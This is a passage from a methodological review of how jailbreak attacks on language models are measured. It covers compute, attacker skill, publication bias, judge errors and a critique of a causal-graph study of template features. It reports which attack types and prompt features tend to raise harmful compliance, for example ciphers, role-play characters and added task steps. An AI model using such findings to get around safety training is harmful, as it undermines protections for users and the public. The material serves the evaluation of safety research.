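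| Attack | Average computing to reach 50% success (trillion operations) | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 22.8 | 94% |
| Rewriting by a model | 38.9 | 97% |
| Gradient search | 399.7 | 73% |

Gradient search took about 17 times as much computing as templates to reach 50% success. Counting only steps would hide this, because each step of the search tests 128 candidate strings. The search ran for only ten steps, while researchers often run it for hundreds, so its final success rate here is probably well below what it could reach.

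The computing an attack needs also depends on the target. Gradient search needed 20 times as much computing against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 as against the 0.5-billion one, while templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Much of that increase reflects the computing needed to run a larger model. Safety training had mixed effects on a version of Qwen3 4B. The rewriting attack needed 43% more computing to reach 50% success than it did against the original, but the success rate of gradient search rose from 36% to 67%.

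Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also found that attacks based on prompting tended to use computation more efficiently than those based on optimisation. They modelled how success grows with computation using a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. This curve can level off below complete success, whereas the formula for independent retries approaches complete success as long as every request has some chance of succeeding. An attack may stop improving because its search has run out of useful changes, even though another kind of attack would still make progress.

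Measures of compute miss work that an attacker did earlier. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a table would count as zero operations, however long someone spent writing it. The low compute figure for templates in Ehghaghi's study partly reflects this. *Fair ASR* also leaves out the manual work of developing templates. The low figure is correct for an attacker who only has to copy a prompt, but it omits the effort that must be counted to tell whether elaborate templates succeed because of their design or because of the work put into them.

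### Attackers with different skill

Two attackers with the same number of attempts and the same computing power may get very different results. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* studied this using more than 500 pairs of language models, with one model in each pair attacking the other. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. An attack method's success rate therefore depends on which model carries it out.

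Attacker skill, like persistence, is a possible confounder. A stronger attacker, whether a model or a person, may write more intricate prompts and also choose better arguments. El Emam and colleagues could check for programmer skill in their software study, but this is seldom possible for attacker skill in public collections of jailbreaks.

The capability study also predicts that human attackers will become less effective as models improve, since human ability stays roughly fixed. This prediction extrapolates from models attacking other models. An expert with help from a capable model might keep up with new targets for much longer than one working alone.

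Expert hours measure this kind of effort more directly than attempts or computing power, because they include time spent thinking. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts searched each for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. They took about 10 minutes to find one in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one. The tests covered complete systems, so better filters may account for some or all of the increase. Less experienced attackers would presumably need longer.

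## Which attacks are recorded and which count as successes

Even when attackers are equally skilled and persistent, the record of their attacks can be misleading if people keep only some of the attempts. A judge then decides which recorded attacks worked, and may make more mistakes on elaborate attacks than on plain ones. Either problem can make complexity correlate with success even if complexity has no effect.

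### How an archive can create a link

Suppose people make 500 simple and 500 complex jailbreak attempts, and 20% of each group succeeds. A company logs every simple attempt in an archive. The complex attempts enter the archive only if their creators publish them, and they publish every success but only one failure in ten. The archived success rate is then 20% for simple attempts and about 71% for complex ones.

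| Attacks | Successes in archive | Failures in archive | Success rate in archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Complex | 100 | 40 | 71% |

The complex attacks look more than three times as successful, although complexity made no difference to any attempt. A larger archive would only give a more precise estimate of this false difference. Adjusting for length or skill would not remove it, because it comes from the failures missing from the archive.

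Let s be the probability that a success enters the archive and f the probability that a failure does. Then

archive odds ratio = true odds ratio × (s/f for complex attacks) ÷ (s/f for simple attacks).

The true odds ratio in this example is 1, but the archive's is 10. If simple attacks had been published under the same rule, both groups would show a 71% success rate and the odds ratio would be 1 again. A collection of published attacks can therefore give a fairer comparison than a mixture of published attacks and complete logs, as long as the collection includes some failures and the same publishing rule applied to every attack.

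Incomplete records of software faults can mislead in the same way.

### Attacks that outlive a patch

Developers train models against the attacks they know about, so a collection of attacks becomes outdated. *Do Anything Now* tested jailbreak prompts from sharing sites on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023. About 71% of the prompts had success rates below 10%. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Such a small edit hardly changes a prompt's length or complexity, which suggests that OpenAI's new safeguard had probably learned to recognize particular wordings. OpenAI did not describe the safeguard, so it may have been a filter rather than further training.

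Patching can bias the observed link between an attack's complexity and its success in either direction. Developers probably hear first about the attacks that most people copy. If those are short, the attacks that still work will mostly be complex, and they will seem to have survived because they were complex when they actually survived because they were obscure. If the most copied attacks are complex, complex attacks from an old collection will mostly fail on a new model.

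There is some evidence of the second pattern. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that optimised strings worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. These strings are very hard to predict, so they are complex by that measure. The researchers suspect that developers had trained the newer models against such strings.

The first pattern may appear in a newer collection. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger safeguards push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks. Most of their 28 jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed systems, and 19 of the 28 use ciphers. But ciphers can help attacks get past filters, so their frequency in this collection is weak evidence of what it takes to defeat safety training.

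Turnover among attacks is also visible in detection results. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. To compare attacks of different ages, researchers could test them on an open-weight model that predates them all, because its developer could not have patched it against any of them.

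### Attacks that get published

JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks in 2023, vetted each prompt before listing it, and users then voted up the prompts that worked, according to Piet and colleagues. Both steps favored successful jailbreaks. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in their dataset are repeated draws from 76 prompts on this site, with popular or fast-rising prompts more likely to be drawn. This sampling suits a detector that has to catch the jailbreaks people actually use. However, the features these prompts share may not be what made them succeed, because the prompts that failed vetting are missing from the comparison.

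Researchers also have reason to publish a new method mainly when it beats existing ones. Suppose twenty teams develop equally good attacks and only the team with the highest measured success rate publishes. Part of that team's result is luck, so its attack will tend to do worse in a new test. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreak methods on three models and found that most scored well below the rates in the original papers, though differences between judges explain part of the gap.

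Publication bias probably makes the link between how elaborate an attack is and how often it succeeds look stronger than it is. New attacks are usually more elaborate than the plain requests they are compared with, and elaborate attacks that fail are unlikely to be published. The size of the bias is unknown because nobody has counted the unpublished failures.

### Requests that a model has just refused

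Many researchers test attacks only on requests that the model refuses when they are stated plainly. This selection makes the success rate before the attack zero, so the attack cannot lower it.

Chance alone can produce such a rise. Suppose a model complies with each of 100 requests on 20% of tries. A researcher asks each request once, drops the 20 that get an answer and keeps the other 80. If the researcher sends those 80 again unchanged, the model will comply with about 16. An attack that does nothing would therefore seem to raise the success rate from 0% to 20%.

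This filter inflates an attack's measured effect relative to no attack. It matters less when comparing a simple attack with a complex one on the same requests, because it inflates the results of both. It also hides any increase in refusals that an attack causes, so a filtered test could not have shown the drop in unsafe answers that Maple and colleagues found in some models under attack.

Studies commonly select test requests by whether models refuse them. Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the latest models from major developers refused. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, reworded harmless mathematics problems to sound sinister, trying up to five versions until the target model refused. For one of their detectors, Piet and colleagues chose ten test requests that two models consistently refused in plain form but answered when the requests were combined with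 well-known jailbreaks. This last filter favours attacks that resemble the well-known ones.

Dropping the filter creates a different problem, because many supposedly harmful requests are harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a set of 160 requests. Even without an attack, some models had success rates of 80% to 94% in certain categories. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A researcher can keep the filter and still avoid the bias by resending the requests that pass it, again without an attack, and using the new answers as the baseline.

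### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a more general quantity, such as the chance that a method succeeds on a certain kind of request. They argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions:

- Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities. It makes little sense to compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one, however accurately doctors record the deaths.
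- Measurement validity means that the rates actually measure those quantities. A biased judge or a badly chosen set of requests can prevent this.

To check the first condition, a reader must know what counts as success, which requests matter and how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code.

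Their main example of incoherence is a comparison by Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. Varying the model's generation settings succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for searching for optimised strings. But the first method drew 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the second drew only one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per answer gives at least one success 98% of the time.

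Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 100 requests, drawing 49 answers to each request under every setting. On the 13B model, about 20% of individual answers were successes at all but the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the answers are), but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

The success rate with retries diverged from the single-answer rate because higher temperatures spread the chance of success over more requests. This left fewer requests with almost no chance, so retries helped more. On the smaller 7B model, the single-answer rate also rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings had some effect there even without retries.

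Elaborate attacks can also look better than plain requests because they get more tries. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods with plain requests, but gave each method about 50 tries per request and the plain requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries at a high temperature on Llama 2 7B, and 83% succeeded. The best of the 17 methods had a reported success rate of 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges, but much of the elaborate attacks' apparent advantage could come from the extra tries.

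### How a judge's errors enter the rate

For a single answer per request, Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of judge error as

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Here α is the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it labels as successes.

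In their example, two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured rate is 46% for the first model, where the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16%. It is 60% for the second, where those rates are 90% and 30%. In the same way, a judge that is equally accurate on a simple and a complex attack against one model could still create a 14-point difference between their measured success rates.

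### Answers that comply but do not help

Elaborate prompts may well lead to more false positives, because they can produce answers that look compliant but are useless. A model might stay in character and agree to help but give no usable information, or it might decode a request incorrectly and answer a different one. A judge that checks only for refusals would count both as successes.

It used to be common to count an attack as a success if the answer contained no stock refusal phrases. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 papers on jailbreaks and found no agreed way to judge success. Searching for refusal phrases was the second most common method, with 23.1% of uses.

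Souly and colleagues measured how far such judges can go wrong. They used 17 jailbreaks on three safety-trained models and one model without safety training, and took the median rating of five people for each of 1,361 answers. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal a score of 0. Otherwise it averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

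Each part lies between 0 and 1. The table shows how much several judges overrated the answers on average, and how well their ranking of jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Judge | Average overrating | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | −0.39 |
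| Language model asked whether the answer is a refusal | 0.35 | −0.29 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.01 | 0.85 |

The negative correlation means that the refusal-phrase search's errors depended heavily on the attack, since overrating every jailbreak equally would have kept them in the right order. Any feature that seemed to predict success under this judge may therefore only have predicted the judge's errors.

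Souly and colleagues suggested that jailbreaks make models less capable. They applied 37 methods to a model without safety training, so the methods could affect only the quality of its answers. The methods that did most to stop refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers in this model. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. However, the team measured refusals by searching for refusal phrases, so an attack that garbled the answers would score high on willingness because garbled text contains no such phrases. This could account for part of the pattern.

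Nikolić and colleagues avoided judging harmful answers altogether. They took harmless biology and mathematics questions with known answers and trained or instructed models to refuse them. They then attacked these models and checked whether the answers were correct. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost, counting only cases in which the model did not refuse:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy.

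The team tested eight attacks on five sets of questions. The tax was highest, at 92%, on mathematics, under an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the grade-school problems, so a loss of that size leaves it solving fewer than one in ten. Many-shot jailbreaking, which uses very long prompts, reduced accuracy only slightly, so a longer prompt does not necessarily make answers less accurate. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose own safety training caused the refusals, two rewriting attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%.

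Nikolić and colleagues found no clear correlation between an attack's success rate and its jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken. Attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes, and larger versions of Llama 3.1 did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues tested newer models and found that stronger ones lost much less. Across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of biology questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement, because many attacks in the newer study used ciphers, and the stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not.

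Zhu and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.69 between accuracy loss and the number of tokens an attack added. Once they controlled for token count, the correlation between accuracy loss and the unpredictability of the text was only 0.13. With only 28 jailbreaks, though, a true correlation of up to about 0.5 remains possible.

A judge that checks only for refusal would therefore tend to overestimate how often long attacks succeed, especially on weaker models. This makes old results hard to combine with new ones.

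Counting only correct answers as successes excludes attacks that defeat safety training but get a useless answer, which is less dangerous. If complexity makes a model more willing to answer but less able to, the number of useful harmful answers could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the model. Explaining why safety training fails requires measuring willingness, and estimating risk also requires measuring ability.

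### Judge errors by type of attack

Later judges look at the content of an answer, but their errors still vary with the attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that four open-weight models had given under five methods, including repeated plain requests. The fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged all of these answers as harmful. People agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also reports that the number of answers fell at each step up the harm scale.)

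That result is compatible with the judge's good performance in 2024, because real successes are rare among the many attempts. If 10,000 attempts contain 10 real successes and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 100 false successes, so only 9% of flagged answers will be harmful.

Four other judges did little better than chance on a set of these answers that was half harmful and half harmless. This result overstates how inaccurate they are in normal use, since the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, answers to plain requests were among the hardest to judge, so the judges' errors did not simply grow with complexity. The HarmBench classifier got only 45% of those answers right. On a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, it got up to 58% right.

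Correcting for the judge's errors changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, repeated sampling with small random changes had the highest measured success rate. It had the lowest after *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that people also called harmful). Repeated sampling made up to 10,000 tries per request, which gave the judge many chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. The ranking of multi-turn attacks in MT-JailBench also changed when the judge changed.

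But multiplying by precision may understate how often repeated sampling succeeds. If 20% of flagged answers are real successes and a request has ten flagged answers, the chance that at least one is real is 89%, assuming the errors are independent.

Judges can also miss real successes, which would make some elaborate attacks look weaker than they are. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 answers that people had labelled. Adding harmless framing around unchanged harmful text reversed the verdicts of general-purpose language models used as judges 57% to 100% of the time, compared with at most 6.7% for a dedicated classifier. A single sentence of refusal at the start accounted for much of the effect on the general-purpose models. Role-play attacks might well produce answers with a fictional frame or a disclaimer, so general-purpose judges could undercount their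 successes.

Researchers define success differently, so human labels do not settle every disagreement. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could call an answer harmful even if its instructions would not work, whereas Souly and colleagues wanted to measure how useful the answer was to an attacker. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful answers as successes when it sorts answers into two groups. An attack that mostly gets partial answers will have a much higher success rate under that rule than under one that requires a full answer.

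Once researchers have chosen a definition, they can label a sample of answers for each type of attack and estimate the judge's error rates separately. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives the true rate for single answers:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This correction gives the true rate of 50% for both models, whose measured rates were 46% and 60%. It needs a judge that can tell successes from failures. If the judge is close to chance, TPR and FPR are almost equal, so the denominator is near zero and a small error in either estimate can change the result greatly.

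## Causal graphs learned from observed attacks

Missing failures and uneven retries are less of a problem when researchers run every attack on the same requests and keep all the results. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with 100 prompt templates in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*. They then used causal discovery methods to try to work out, from the data alone, which variables cause which. They concluded that features such as a virtuous character and the number of steps in a task directly cause harmful answers.

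### What an arrow means

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Most methods forbid loops, so no variable can cause itself through a chain of others. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) explain in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* that an arrow from X to Y is a prediction that if someone holds every other variable in the graph fixed, changing X will change Y, but changing Y will not change X. An arrow from role-play to harmful answers is therefore a prediction that role-play affects harmful answers even when length and every other variable in the graph stay the same.

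PC, one of the oldest causal discovery algorithms, starts by linking every pair of variables. It then removes the link between two variables if they are no longer associated after controlling for some of the others. For example, if role-play prompts succeed more often only because they are longer, role-play and success should be unrelated among prompts of the same length.

This procedure often cannot find the direction of a link. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, give the standard case, which applied to jailbreaks looks like this:

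role-play → length → success

role-play ← length → success

Both graphs imply that role-play and success are no longer associated once length is held fixed, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two graphs. The software studies had the same problem with class size.

Two causes of the same effect leave a distinctive pattern. Suppose role-play and encoding both lengthen prompts but are otherwise unrelated. Across all prompts, the two are not associated, but among prompts of the same length, those without role-play will more often contain encoding. The PC algorithm uses such patterns to draw its first arrows.

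### What the algorithms assume

PC and many similar methods depend on several assumptions:

- There are no hidden common causes. If an unmeasured variable affects two measured ones, the algorithm may wrongly link the two directly.
- Effects do not cancel out (faithfulness). If role-play weakened refusal but the added length strengthened it equally, role-play and success would look unrelated and the algorithm would miss both effects.
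- The statistical tests give correct answers about which associations are real. This usually requires many independent observations.

*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) notes that one generally cannot verify the first two assumptions from observational data. Pan and colleagues used methods that assume there are no hidden common causes, whereas the FCI algorithm allows for them and marks the links it cannot resolve.

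Causal graphs learned from real data are often inaccurate. *CausalArena* (2026) compared learned graphs with reference graphs for 13 real datasets, using the F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds every true arrow and no false ones. Two established methods averaged 0.28 and 0.26, while a baseline with a random component averaged 0.20.

### Thirty-five thousand attempts

Pan and colleagues collected some templates from public sources and wrote others themselves. They put each of 50 harmful requests into each template and sent the resulting 5,000 prompts to seven models from 2023 and 2024, for a total of 35,000 attempts. The models were three versions of Qwen, plus Baichuan 2, Llama 3 8B, GLM-4 9B and GPT-4o.

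A language model sorted the answers into five overlapping types: harmful, warning, refusal, guidance and neutral. Its instructions defined harm broadly, according to Chinese laws and values, and one published example of a harmful answer is a crude insult about a celebrity. The results therefore cover offensive text as well as dangerous information.

The researchers labelled each prompt with 37 readable features, using programs for simple ones such as template length and GPT-4o for others such as tone. Several features describe complexity, including the number of task steps, the amount of background information and lexical richness (the type-token ratio).

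With the five answer types, this gave 42 variables. The graph learner combined the labels with an internal representation of the prompt from Qwen 2.5 7B. It then searched for a matrix A of arrow weights that let it reconstruct the data, subject to

trace[(I + α(A ∘ A))^m] − m = 0.

Here m is the number of variables, I is the identity matrix, α is a positive constant, and A ∘ A squares each weight. The trace exceeds m whenever a chain of arrows leads back to its start, so the condition rules out loops.

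The learned graph has 213 arrows. The most frequent direct causes of harmful answers were disguising the request by encoding or formatting ("encryption type"), a positive character, a background task, the number of task steps and the amount of background information. Template length is not among these five, but in one path that Pan and colleagues show, it leads to a commanding tone, which leads to harmful answers.

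The same five features are the top direct causes of warnings, and four of them are among the top five for refusals. Some overlap makes sense, because a feature that raises compliance should lower refusals. But the lists omit the direction of each effect, so they do not distinguish features that defeat safety training from features that trigger it.

### What the crossed design rules out

Every template was tested on the same requests and models, so a template cannot look effective just because someone used it on easy requests or a weak model. That could happen in the everyday conversations that Creo and colleagues analysed. The prompts were also fixed in advance, so their length could not grow in response to refusals.

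The design does not balance the features within a template. Suppose experienced attackers wrote 40 of the templates and beginners wrote 60. The experienced attackers' templates succeed on 40% of requests because they argue more persuasively, and the beginners' succeed on 10%. If 30 of the experienced attackers' templates and 15 of the beginners' include a positive character, templates with one will succeed 30% of the time and templates without one about 15%, even if the character has no effect. Persuasiveness is not one of the 37 features, so the learning algorithm could easily draw an arrow from the character to harmful answers.

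The graph also has no variable for which model answered. Every model received every template, so this does not bias the average, but it hides differences like those Wei and colleagues found between GPT-4 and Claude. Three of the seven models are versions of Qwen, so the average gives that family more weight.

### One hundred templates

Most of the features describe the template, so they don't change with the request inserted into it or the model that answers. A feature found in only five templates is present in 1,750 attempts, but those attempts test only five pieces of text. Evidence about template features should therefore be counted by template rather than by attempt.

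The effective sample size shows how much this matters. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* gives the formula for a study of heart cells, where many cells come from each animal. With 100 templates and 350 attempts per template, it becomes

effective sample size = 35,000 / (1 + 349ρ),

where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between templates. If ρ is 0.1, the 35,000 attempts are worth about 975 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 199, and if it is 1, they are worth 100. More requests would measure each template more precisely, but only more templates would show whether a feature works in other texts. One hundred templates are few for separating the effects of 37 features, especially since attackers tend to use some of them together.

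Treating the attempts as independent makes weak associations look certain. Pan and colleagues also ran PC for comparison, with Fisher's Z test at the 5% level. The test keeps a link when

√(n − k − 3) × |arctanh(r)| > 1.96,

where n is the number of rows, r is the correlation after accounting for k other variables, and 1.96 is the usual cut-off. With 35,000 rows and no other variables, a correlation of about 0.01 is enough. With 100 rows it would have to be about 0.2. The test also assumes linear relationships and normally distributed data, although most of the 37 features are categories.

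Methods for dependent data exist. Chen and Zhou (2024), in *Causal Discovery on Dependent Binary Data*, estimated and removed the dependence between rows, then recovered causal graphs much more accurately than standard methods did on the original data.

Repeated templates also affect the prediction results. Pan and colleagues' classifier predicted the type of answer with an F1 score of 0.81 on 5,000 held-out attempts. They balanced the split by answer type, not by template, so the classifier had probably seen nearly every template during training. It may have learned which templates work without learning which features make them work. Evaluating the classifier on templates excluded from training would test this.

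### Built-in constraints and rival graphs

Pan and colleagues limited which arrows the learner could draw, allowing 628 of the 1,764 cells in a 42-by-42 table of variables. Some constraints are plainly right. For example, an answer cannot cause a feature of the prompt, because the prompt comes first.

Other constraints make relationships that hold by definition look causal. Within each family of attacks, arrows could run only from broad categories to narrower ones, such as from "character setting" to "positive character". But a prompt with a positive character necessarily has a character setting. Nobody can add a positive character while holding "character setting" at "none", so the experiment whose result the arrow is supposed to predict is impossible.

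The constraints also forbid arrows between attack families, such as from encoding to hijacking (forcing a change of task or viewpoint). If template writers often combined the two, the learning algorithm has to account for the association through other variables. *Mitigating Prior Errors in Causal Structure Learning* (2023) warns that if a strict constraint like this is wrong, the learned graph cannot be fully correct, and the error can spread to other parts of it.

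Some arrows between features look backwards. One path runs from lexical richness (type-token ratio) to the amount of background information, and then to harmful answers. Adding background information to a template would usually change its type-token ratio, but an effect in the other direction is hard to explain.

Pan and colleagues gave the same constraints to two other algorithms:

| Algorithm | Arrows | Share of the 628 allowed |
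|---|---|---|
| PC | 174 | 28% |
| Pan and colleagues' learner | 213 | 34% |
| DirectLiNGAM | 381 | 61% |

Pan and colleagues describe their graph as the best balance between too few arrows and too many. But without knowing the true graph, there is no reason to prefer a middle number of arrows. The number also depends on the cut-off for dropping weak arrows. They give a default of 0.3, yet the arrows in one of their printed examples have weights between 0.012 and 0.037, so the final graph evidently used a different cut-off or scale.

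The learner found every link that PC found, and DirectLiNGAM found every link that the learner found. This is some evidence that the 174 shared links reflect real associations. It is much weaker evidence of causation, because all three algorithms used the same templates and constraints, and none could account for hidden common causes. Glymour and colleagues point out that even an algorithm that gives stable results may be wrong about causes.

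The units of measurement might affect the arrows too. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) found that learners of this general type can be biased towards arrows pointing to high-variance variables. Template length in tokens varies far more than a yes-or-no feature, so rerunning the analysis with rescaled features would be a useful check.

### The shuffled-data test

To test whether the graph reflected more than chance, Pan and colleagues shuffled the data to break the link between features and answers, then retrained the system. The number of arrows fell from 213 to 78. They took this as evidence of causal dependencies rather than spurious correlations.

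Shuffling removes both causal and non-causal associations. If persuasive writers happen to like positive characters, that correlation disappears from shuffled data just as a causal effect would. The test therefore shows that features and answers are associated, but it cannot show why, or which way the arrows between features should run.

The two graphs differ by 135 additions, deletions or reversals, which is exactly the difference between their arrow counts, 213 and 78. All 78 arrows in the shuffled graph must therefore also appear in the original, so more than a third of the original graph does not depend on how the models responded. These may be arrows between features, which the shuffle could have left intact.

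### Did the rewriting change one feature?

Pan and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite prompts so as to strengthen the features that the graph names as direct causes. This is closer to an experiment, because it changes the prompts. The share that got a harmful answer rose in all twelve comparisons:

| Target model | Their own prompts | StrongREJECT requests | TwinBreak requests |
|---|---|---|---|
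| Qwen | 23.7% to 28.0% | 6.7% to 12.8% | 12.0% to 18.7% |
| Baichuan 2 | 35.6% to 38.8% | 0% to 12.8% | 11.0% to 26.8% |
| Llama 3 | 14.3% to 15.1% | 1.7% to 3.6% | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| GLM-4 | 34.9% to 38.1% | 10.0% to 17.7% | 24.0% to 29.9% |

The gains on their own prompts are small, at 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points. Some of the larger relative gains start from very low success rates. The starting percentages for the two public sets are consistent with sets of 60 and 100 requests. If so, Llama 3 began with one success on each.

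The rewriting probably changed several features at once. Pan and colleagues trained the rewriting model by weakening one feature at a time in existing jailbreak prompts and teaching the model to turn the weakened versions back into the originals. The model learned to write text that resembles jailbreaks, so when told to add task steps to a plain request, it may also add framing, pressure or a change of tone. The instructions required the chosen feature to increase but did not require the others to stay fixed.

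In one published example, a rewrite meant to increase the number of task steps added a demand about the wording of the answer. This demand is an extra step, but it is also the kind of instruction that competes with refusal in Wei and colleagues' account, so the attack could have succeeded for either reason.

Pan and colleagues tested whether added length could explain the gains. They padded prompts of about 137 tokens with seven or so meaningless tokens, nearly as many as the rewriting added. Attack success rose by at most one percentage point on Qwen and fell slightly on Llama 3, so the extra tokens alone are unlikely to have caused the gains. The test is weak evidence about length in general, since the effects in long-context experiments came from thousands of tokens. It also does not separate the effect of task steps from that of the other content the rewriting added. A better comparison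 would use the same rewriting model to strengthen features that are not causes in the graph.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only template-based attacks, and leave optimised strings and newer models to future work. Within those limits, their graph is most useful as a list of candidates for controlled interventions. Glymour and colleagues describe a similar use in plant genetics, where researchers ran PC on repeated subsamples of 47 plant samples to rank genes that might affect flowering time. Five of the top 25 genes were already known causes. Experimenters could test nine of the others in mutant plants, and four of these affected flowering time.

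## Experiments that change one feature at a time

The features in Pan and colleagues' graph remain candidate causes until someone changes one of them and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. Since 2024, researchers have tried this with the tense of a request, persuasion, verse and formatting, and small changes of wording often had large effects. No published experiment appears to vary complexity while holding length and the number of attempts fixed.

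### Designs and what they rule out

Experimenters can combine several designs, each of which deals with a different rival explanation:

| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs: the same request with and without the feature | One group having easier requests | Anything else that the rewording changed |
| Placebo text of equal length | An effect of extra text in general | Effects of the placebo's own content |
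| Random assignment | Differences in who attacks and when | Features that come bundled in one prompt |
| Factorial crossing: every combination of several features | Confusion between features that usually occur together | Features that nobody varied |
| Graded doses: several levels of one feature | A result peculiar to one level | Other features that rise with the dose |

Matched pairs are easier to arrange with language models than with people, because a model starts each conversation with no memory of the version it has already answered. The same model can therefore receive both versions many times. Random assignment is then useful mainly for spreading the conditions over time, in case the provider updates the model during the experiment. It matters much more when people write the attacks, because persistent people might otherwise choose to write the elaborate prompts.

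A control condition can itself change how often a model complies. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine models on 60 questions that asked for a critical opinion about some kind of institution. The wording of each question stayed the same, and only the opening of the conversation varied. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 29.8% of the time with no opening, 13.8% after it had refused a more extreme version of the question, and 0.3% after it had answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. The earlier refusal therefore lowered compliance by 16 percentage points compared with no opening, but raised it by 13.5 points compared with the harmless opening. The choice of control would have changed the conclusion for five of the nine models.

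Jordan's best-matched comparison used the same 60 extreme requests as openings in two conditions. The final question was a milder version of the opening request in one condition and about something unrelated in the other. Compliance was higher with the related opening on all nine models, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. Length and number of turns were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how the opening relates to the question.

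Factorial crossing shows whether the effect of one feature depends on another. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of models that use tools, divides harmful requests into a topic (A), a requested operation (B) and a detail that makes the request more specific (C). Each part is either present in its original form (1) or neutralised or removed (0), which gives eight versions of each request. If ρ is the rate at which the model accepts a version, the main effect of the operation is

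β_B = ¼ Σ [ρ(A, 1, C) − ρ(A, 0, C)],

where the sum covers the four combinations of A and C. An experimenter who changed only the operation in the original requests would see just one of these four differences, and could not tell whether the operation matters only when the topic is harmful.

The method also works with more features. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) tests every combination of one setting in the system prompt and four manipulative styles in the user's message, which gives 32 versions of each question. Its questions are harmless, but jailbreak researchers could use the same design.

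### Why one rewording changes several things

Rephrasing "Write a guide to baking bread" as "How did people bake bread?" changes the tense, turns a command into a question, drops the request for a guide, and shortens the prompt. If a model refused the first request and answered the second, any of these changes could be the reason.

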